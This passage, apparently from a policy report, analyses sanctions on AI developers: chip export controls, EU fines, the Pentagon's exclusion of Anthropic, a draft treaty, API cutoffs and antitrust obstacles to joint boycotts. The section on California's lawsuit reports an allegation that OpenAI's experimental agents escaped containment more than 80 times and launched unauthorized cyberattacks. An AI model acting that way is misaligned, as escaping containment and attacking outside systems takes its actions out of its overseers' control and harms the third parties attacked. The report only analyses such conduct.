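| Exclusion from government contracts | A government that buys AI | Its suppliers | Hours to six months | A supplier it may depend on | Yes, but lost customers may not return |
| Treaty sanctions | Member states | States that break or reject the treaty | No such treaty is in force | Trade, and possibly peace | Depends on the measure |

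### How the US controls on AI chips work

The first US controls on advanced AI chips date from October 7, 2022, and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tightened them a year later. A company needs a BIS licence to sell a chip above a performance threshold to a Chinese buyer, and BIS refuses licences for the most powerful chips by default.

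The 2022 threshold combined a chip's computing speed with the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lowered the data rate of its A100 and H100, left their computing speed alone and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In 2023 BIS dropped the data rate and switched to a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

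$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}.$$

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just under BIS's lower threshold of 2,400. A numerical limit on AI training would give developers a similar incentive to stay just below it.

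The controls also depend on who is buying. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that need a licence for controlled American goods. In 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended that change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence for advanced chips, wherever the chips are delivered.

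In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved the headquarters rule into a much larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new regulation. This left it unclear whether the headquarters rule still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes how BIS had to explain, on May 31, 2026, that the rule was still in force. By then, Quartz (2026) reported, it was uncertain whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice.

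### Looser in January 2026, tighter in November

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set out the details in January 2026. The bureau now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, AMD's MI325X barely qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

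The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory tests the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who rents them remotely. The government also collects a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the US on their way to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The villages in Ostrom's account let their patrols keep what they collected from offenders, whereas here the government earns money by lifting the sanction, which gives it a reason to do so whether or not the target has changed.

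US policy changed again in November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk of diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19, while members of Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through the company Megaspeed. Renting out a large block of restricted chips now counts as exporting them, and companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

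Cheang and colleagues' simulated regulator also did best when it revised its limits often, but it had a fixed goal, the group's total consumption. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) identifies the desired end state of US export controls, and how to measure their success, as unresolved questions.

### How much computing power the controls deny

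Chinese manufacturers can't yet replace what the export controls keep out. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, gives rough estimates of the limits on their production. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but China's own production of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only 275,000 to 300,000. Between 5% and 20% of the Ascend chips made in China work, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Taiwan.

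Introl's *The H200 Paradox* cites think-tank warnings that H200 sales up to the new cap could increase China's domestic AI computing power by 250%. If so, a full ban would hold China to about 29% ($1/3.5$) of the computing power it would have with those sales. That is an upper estimate of the ban's effect, because it assumes that China would buy every chip the cap allows. In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*), but Introl reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. The US State Department held up shipments for a security review.

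Smuggling has undone a good part of the export controls' effect. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the research company of that name, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million H100-generation chips, more than Huawei planned to make in 2026. Enforcement looks small by comparison. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* describes an investigation, unsealed in December 2025, into $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 each, that is 6,400 chips, less than 1% of the estimated million.

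The export controls cost American companies sales. When the US began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in one quarter for stock and orders it could no longer use. The November 2026 rule affected new business quickly. Within about two weeks, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, though the delays may cost little. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

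### Do export controls punish unsafe development?

So far, export controls have penalized developers for their capability and nationality. The January rule sets conditions on American supply, the chip's specifications and the identity of the users. None of these depends on whether the Chinese buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities or could contain a model that tried to escape. According to CyberScoop, the November rule aims to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models, and these companies lose access regardless of how careful they are.

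In the deterrence condition with mistaken punishment, $(q-e)F > g$, let $q$ be the chance that a reckless Chinese developer loses access to chips and $e$ the chance that a careful one does. Under a rule based on headquarters, the two are equal because a Chinese developer gains no chips by becoming safer. The left side is therefore zero, however large the penalty $F$ is.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule came closest to rewarding good conduct. Part of its purpose, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to give countries and companies access to the most advanced American models and large chip clusters if they accepted certain safety and security measures. BIS gave up enforcing the rule in the month most of its requirements were due to begin.

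Like the time-out beam in Harvest, export controls can help without deterring anyone. If fewer companies can train the largest models, fewer can lose control of one. This benefit depends on whether the remaining companies use their lead to test for longer or race each other as before. In Han and colleagues' race model, a team that can slow its rival at little loss to itself gains from doing so at any level of risk, so a government's decision to impose such a control is weak evidence of whether it thinks the target is unsafe.

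### Distillation

A developer short of chips can save computing power by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

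The Chinese developers are accused of distilling US models, which does not break a safety rule. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. A US official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

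An advisory imposes no penalty on the companies it names. Like the mark on offenders in the berry game, it leaves others to act. The chip rule that followed in November does hurt Chinese developers, but it applies to them because of where they are headquartered, whether or not they have distilled an American model.

One safety argument for acting against distillation is that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. A government making this argument would have to show that the copies are more dangerous, not just that distillation helps a rival advance faster.

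### Fines and market bans in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates the safety practices of any developer that offers models in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

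Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing to hand over documents or to give it access to a model for evaluation. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide might do best to refuse.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A completed case against a model provider by December 2026 would therefore be surprisingly quick. No developer has been fined under these powers yet, so any deterrent effect so far comes from the threat of a fine.

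A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue. Suppose a company skips a six-week safety test to release a model early, and the model raises its revenue by 20% during those six weeks. The company gains about 2.3% of its annual revenue. A 3% fine would deter it if the fine were certain, but with a one-in-two chance of being fined, the expected loss is only 1.5%. The gain is larger for a developer that expects early release to bring a lasting lead. This is the case in the short version of Han and colleagues' race, where losing market income barely deterred unsafe teams.

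Under Article 93, the Commission can go further and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Such measures can work quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy almost immediately. The service came back about four weeks later, after OpenAI had changed how it informed users and handled objections. Although the case concerned privacy, it followed the pattern Ostrom's graduated sanctions aim for, because OpenAI knew what it had done and how to end the penalty.

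A market ban takes the product away from users in the banning country. A ban in Europe doesn't stop a company from training the same model in the United States, so it reduces what the developer earns but barely slows its development.

### American states and the suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, New York's law will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if a court counted 80 violations of California's law, the maximum would be $80 million, which is small for a company with revenues in the billions.

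California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the state had served the company with a subpoena. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The complaint alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorized cyberattacks, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026).

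Of the government actions discussed here, California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to punishing unsafe development itself. It concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, and a more careful company with equally capable models would have given the state fewer grounds to sue. California argues that one attack, on the AI platform Hugging Face, was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of flaws. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations at trial.

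Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive claims about safety. Nuisance law is much older than AI and applies even if the defendant never agreed to a limit. A court that finds a public nuisance can also order the defendant to remove the hazard, which could change how OpenAI tests its models when a fine might not.

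Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes an accusation that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, material already public and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a penalty for withholding information would make violations easier to detect. But outsiders know about some of these incidents because OpenAI disclosed them, and a developer that sees disclosure followed by a lawsuit may disclose less. For this reason, regulators in other industries are often more lenient with people who report their own failures.

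### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government also imposed a severe sanction on an American AI developer, in a case that looks very different from California's. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

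The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. Formal letters dated March 3 followed. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

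The department relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The results conflict in practice, although each court considered a different law.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
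| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| State of the designation | Set aside, and the court barred the government from enforcing it | In force |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

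The department's first concern was Anthropic's control over its model. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that a company that refused some lawful uses and could alter its model's guardrails might make the software fail during an operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court's majority found this argument sufficient. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to switch off a model it had delivered, but that it shapes each new version through training, and the military can't keep using an old one forever. The majority accepted that the company meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law.

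Anthropic's reasons were that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human oversight, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also pointed out that it could not see the military's prompts or change a model once installed. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

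The two courts also disagreed about motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She noted that the department was still negotiating a contract on March 4, a day after designating the company a security risk, and that Michael wrote that day that the two sides were "very close". Agencies later began using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. The D.C. Circuit's majority found instead that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term.

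On either account, the sanction supported the department's own contract term, which Hegseth had made compulsory for AI contracts in January 2026, rather than a safety rule shared by AI developers. Anthropic was sanctioned for keeping two restrictions that had been in place for two years, during which the department gave it a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Because the company was punished for holding back, the commons-game term "antisocial punishment" describes the sanction better than "enforcement" does.

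The department would reject that description. In its view, elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and a supplier that reserves a veto is the one breaking a norm that protects everybody. That is a serious argument for buying from another supplier, which both sides agree the department may do, but a much weaker one for forbidding every military contractor to do unrelated business with the company. Government lawyers retreated from that ban in court, saying contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

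The sanction took effect faster than a fine would have. The government's purchasing agency suspended Claude on the day of Trump's order, and more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A preliminary injunction on March 26 prevented much of this loss. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation and described the likely harm as "relatively contained", in a decision quoted by MeriTalk.

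Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That threat discourages restraint by other developers, because a company considering a new limit on the use of its models, or on some of their capabilities, now has to ask whether a customer with the power to blacklist it will object. The case is weaker evidence about companies that only test their models carefully, since nobody punished Anthropic for testing.

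### Sanctions in a draft treaty

National measures either don't reach developers in other countries or, like the chip controls, affect them regardless of what they do. A treaty could tie sanctions to an agreed limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if built with present methods, published a detailed draft of such a treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

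The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require supervision of those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. The ban's threshold is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024, so it would stop new frontier models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

The arithmetic explains why the draft controls chips so tightly. At half its top speed an H100 performs about $5\times10^{14}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take

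$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 5\times10^{14}} \approx 1.25\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about four years, to reach the limit. A hundred thousand would reach it in under six hours. Inspectors who waited for signs of a forbidden run would come too late, so they need to know beforehand where the chips are and what they are doing.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories can make them. Member states would also use inspections, intelligence and whistleblower reports. Chips already sold are harder to find. A million smuggled H100s, roughly the number implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate, could be split into more than 60,000 groups of 16. Hidden groups could work together over a network, but less efficiently, and using more groups would require more people to keep the secret.

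Better training methods are a second way around the limit, because they let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Such research is much harder to detect than a data centre, since a few people working on an algorithm don't use an unusual amount of electricity. $q$ would therefore be much lower for this offence than for an illegal training run, and the treaty would depend more on informants.

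Under the draft, violators could face trade restrictions and other pressure, and in the extreme case sabotage or military force against their AI hardware. It is doubtful that anyone would carry out such a threat against a nuclear power. But the sanctions would also apply to states outside the agreement, so a government could not escape them by declining to join. This addresses a weakness in Han and colleagues' voluntary commitments, under which a single rival that refuses to sign sets everyone racing again.

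## Exclusion by other developers and by suppliers

A developer can refuse to deal with a rival, though it can't fine the rival or order a model off the market. It can withhold security information, public support, a seat on joint bodies and access to its own models, and it can try to hire the rival's staff. Chip makers, cloud companies, insurers, investors and employees can also withhold what a developer needs.

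### Cutting off access to models

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to them. The seller can switch off a customer's access within minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut off competitors in this way.

| Date | Who cut off access | Target | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was trying to buy | It would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI |
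| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Companies under majority Chinese control | National security and the risk of distillation |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Its terms forbid using Claude to build competing products |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had just bought | Past contract violations and alleged distillation |

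Most of these decisions had a commercial motive. The State of AI reports that Windsurf had less than five days' notice, and that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the reason in the table. In WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, an Anthropic spokesperson objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. The contract term, which VentureBeat quotes, bars customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", however careful or reckless they are.

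The ban on Chinese-controlled companies had more to do with safety. Anthropic argued that such companies might have to share data with their governments, and that they could use Claude for military purposes or to train rival models. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so if the ban was punishment, it was costly punishment. But the ban was based on ownership, as US chip controls are, so a Chinese-owned company could not regain access by becoming safer.

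OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor mixed the two motives. According to Forkast, OpenAI gave notice two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, and set November 12, 2026 as the shutoff date. OpenAI cited sworn testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. IDC (2026) points out that the decision also helps Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by removing OpenAI's models from a leading alternative. Developers who use Cursor can still reach OpenAI's models with their own API keys, and Anthropic still supplies Cursor with Claude.

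Losing access to a rival's model is an inconvenience for a frontier developer. xAI's co-founder told staff that they would be less productive for a time and would speed up work on their own coding models. In Han and colleagues' short race, a sanction worked only if it affected who won, and losing access to a rival's model probably doesn't. The loss is a bigger threat to small companies that build products on someone else's model, but those companies aren't training the most dangerous systems.

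Cutting off access can also make a breach harder to detect, because developers test one another's models. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A developer that wanted to punish a rival for unsafe work would have good reason to insist that the rival allow it the same access in return.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The main joint body for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that helps its members share information about safety and security risks. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has no legal authority over them, so it cannot fine them, inspect their computers without permission or stop a release. It could presumably expel a member or leave it out of briefings, but there is no public case of the Forum doing either over a broken safety commitment.

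Expulsion would also be a weak threat. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, trains frontier models without being a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Expulsion could even make a careless developer more dangerous, because the company would stop receiving warnings about vulnerabilities in its models. Fining an over-harvester in Harvest has no comparable side effect.

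The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of competition law, its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Companies that won't discuss joint action against Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation are unlikely to plan it against a fellow member.

They would also struggle to establish that a member had broken a commitment. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. This would help detect violations, but rivals may not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted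 most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but with such redactions a rival deciding whether to impose a sanction would have to rely on the evaluator's word.

### Why a joint boycott is legally risky

A company acting alone can usually stop dealing with another, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies to agreements between companies. If several developers agreed to deny a rival access to their models, a court might treat this as a group boycott. An agreement not to hire the rival's staff, or to stop it from hiring theirs, would raise similar problems.

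Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, sees a risk of this kind in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. The members include Google and CrowdStrike but not OpenAI or smaller security firms. Singh argues that a court could treat the exclusion as a concerted refusal to deal, even though the project's declared purpose is to protect rather than punish.

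American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreed pause might be one of these because, on its face, it is an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer and others with similar models pause.

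If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor that can trigger pauses are easier to defend than a formal agreement among the developers, though one company's failed test still restricts another's output. A formal agreement is the riskiest option. Felstead warns that verification and consequences for defection, which would make a pause work, would also prove that an illegal agreement existed. Adding a penalty for defectors would therefore strengthen the case against the companies that complied.

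A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out.

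On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for triple damages, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and other executives' public replies as acceptance, and contains no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had written that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as proof of intent. They have yet to prove that there was an agreement, but the case gives every developer's lawyers a reason to discourage public support for a rival's safety proposal.

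### Proposals for a safe harbour

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would create a safe harbour for AI companies, which is a legal rule that protects specified conduct from liability. Just Security lists six kinds of risk that the bill covers, including biological and cyber weapons, distillation by China and other named countries, and substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Under the bill, companies could share information about these risks, help each other deal with them, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model.

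To qualify for the protection, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse. The article's claim that abuse is highly unlikely deserves some caution, because its writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill and support it.

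As described, the bill would protect developers that delay together, but it doesn't explicitly protect them if they jointly punish one that refuses. The developers could argue that cutting off the defector counted as helping to deal with the risk. But excluding a competitor nearly always has commercial benefits, so it would be hard to prove that safety was the sole purpose.

A less ambitious remedy is official guidance. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could signal that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. This could include business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a planned collaboration. One expert warned that industries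 have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Singh notes that the department quickly issued business review letters to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the consumers' lawsuit.

The Trump administration has shown little support for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. A later Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the administration believed the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition.

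### Responding to a rival by relaxing safeguards

A developer can also respond to a rival's breach by lowering its own standards. Several companies allow for this in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which safeguards they will use as their models become more capable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer". Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could similarly "decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection. Anthropic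 would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the protocols also depended partly on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

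The argument for these clauses is sound when the danger is misuse. If a dangerous model is already available, anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that one, so withholding a second model prevents less harm than withholding the first. The argument is weaker when a developer might lose control of its own system, because a second system adds another chance of disaster, however badly the first company behaves. If each of two systems independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%.

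In Harvest, the equivalent would be to strip the next patch because a neighbour stripped the first. The agent would get some apples that the neighbour might otherwise have taken, but the first patch would not be restored, and the restrained agents would lose the second as well. Unlike a fine, which falls on the offender, relaxing safeguards spreads the loss over everyone, including people who don't use AI.

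The threat could still deter a rival that skips safeguards only to gain a lead, since it would lose that lead once others skipped them too. But the clauses are poorly designed for this because they permit a company to respond without committing it to do so, so a rival cannot be sure that anyone will respond. In Han and colleagues' short race, a team that copied an unsafe rival was also already too far behind to stop it from winning the prize.

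OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but doesn't prevent a general decline. Suppose four developers each have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and one drops to 3. If the other three have the same clause, each can drop to 4 and still be more protective than the first. The clause doesn't require them to return to 8 if the first developer improves.

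A company can also offer to restrain itself on the condition that others do the same. In a June 2026 article, Felstead quotes an earlier essay from the Anthropic Institute in which Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The signers in Han and colleagues' model offer restraint on similar terms, and a single refusal would defeat either offer.

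### The exchange over limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on capability that would be set in steps. Under OpenAI's second principle, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

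They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss. If a model's average loss is $L$, its perplexity is

$$e^{L}.$$

A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for each developer's models until that developer had met the safety condition.

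Kaplan replied on December 4. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out.

Altman and Brockman's proposal contains no penalty for a developer that ignores the limit. Kaplan's objections concern the measure, and meeting them would not give anyone the power to enforce a limit. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would adopt the limits individually, so a developer that crossed one would be breaking its own promise, and the limits would not bind a developer that had never adopted them.

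The exchange of loss curves was a small act of cooperation. Developers can continue it without punishing anyone, since each can stop publishing if the others do. The curves help detect breaches, but a company that wanted to hide one would publish nothing.

### Suppliers, investors and employees

**Chip makers** have the most leverage over a developer that is about to expand. Nvidia could refuse to sell it new chips, but the developer's existing chips would keep running. Google would be harder to affect because it designs its own. Nvidia sells to nearly all the developers and has invested in some of them, and in November 2025 it committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It has stopped shipments when US rules required it to, but no chip maker is publicly known to have cut off a developer on its own initiative for breaking a safety rule.

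**Cloud companies** can act faster, because they can switch off chips that a developer is already using. In January 2021, Amazon suspended the social network Parler over violent content with about a day's notice, and Parler was mostly offline for a month. Parler was a small customer, but a frontier developer may account for a large share of a cloud company's growth. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google competes with both developers, so a court or the public might suspect its motives if it cut off either one.

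Insurers can raise premiums for careless companies or refuse to cover them. They profit from selling policies, however, and have little past experience to use in pricing a catastrophe. So far they have mainly avoided the risk altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion that applies to careful and careless companies alike gives neither a reason to improve. The largest developers could also go without insurance and pay claims themselves.

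**Investors** can withhold the money for the next training run or attach conditions to it. They have used this leverage for commercial ends. For example, SoftBank's 2025 agreement to invest in OpenAI let it reduce the amount by $10 billion if the company did not restructure in time. Investors gain from a developer's speed but share the risk of a disaster with everyone else. Karpf reports that Anthropic is preparing an initial public offering, which would spread ownership over many shareholders, each with less influence and less reason to study the company's safety work.

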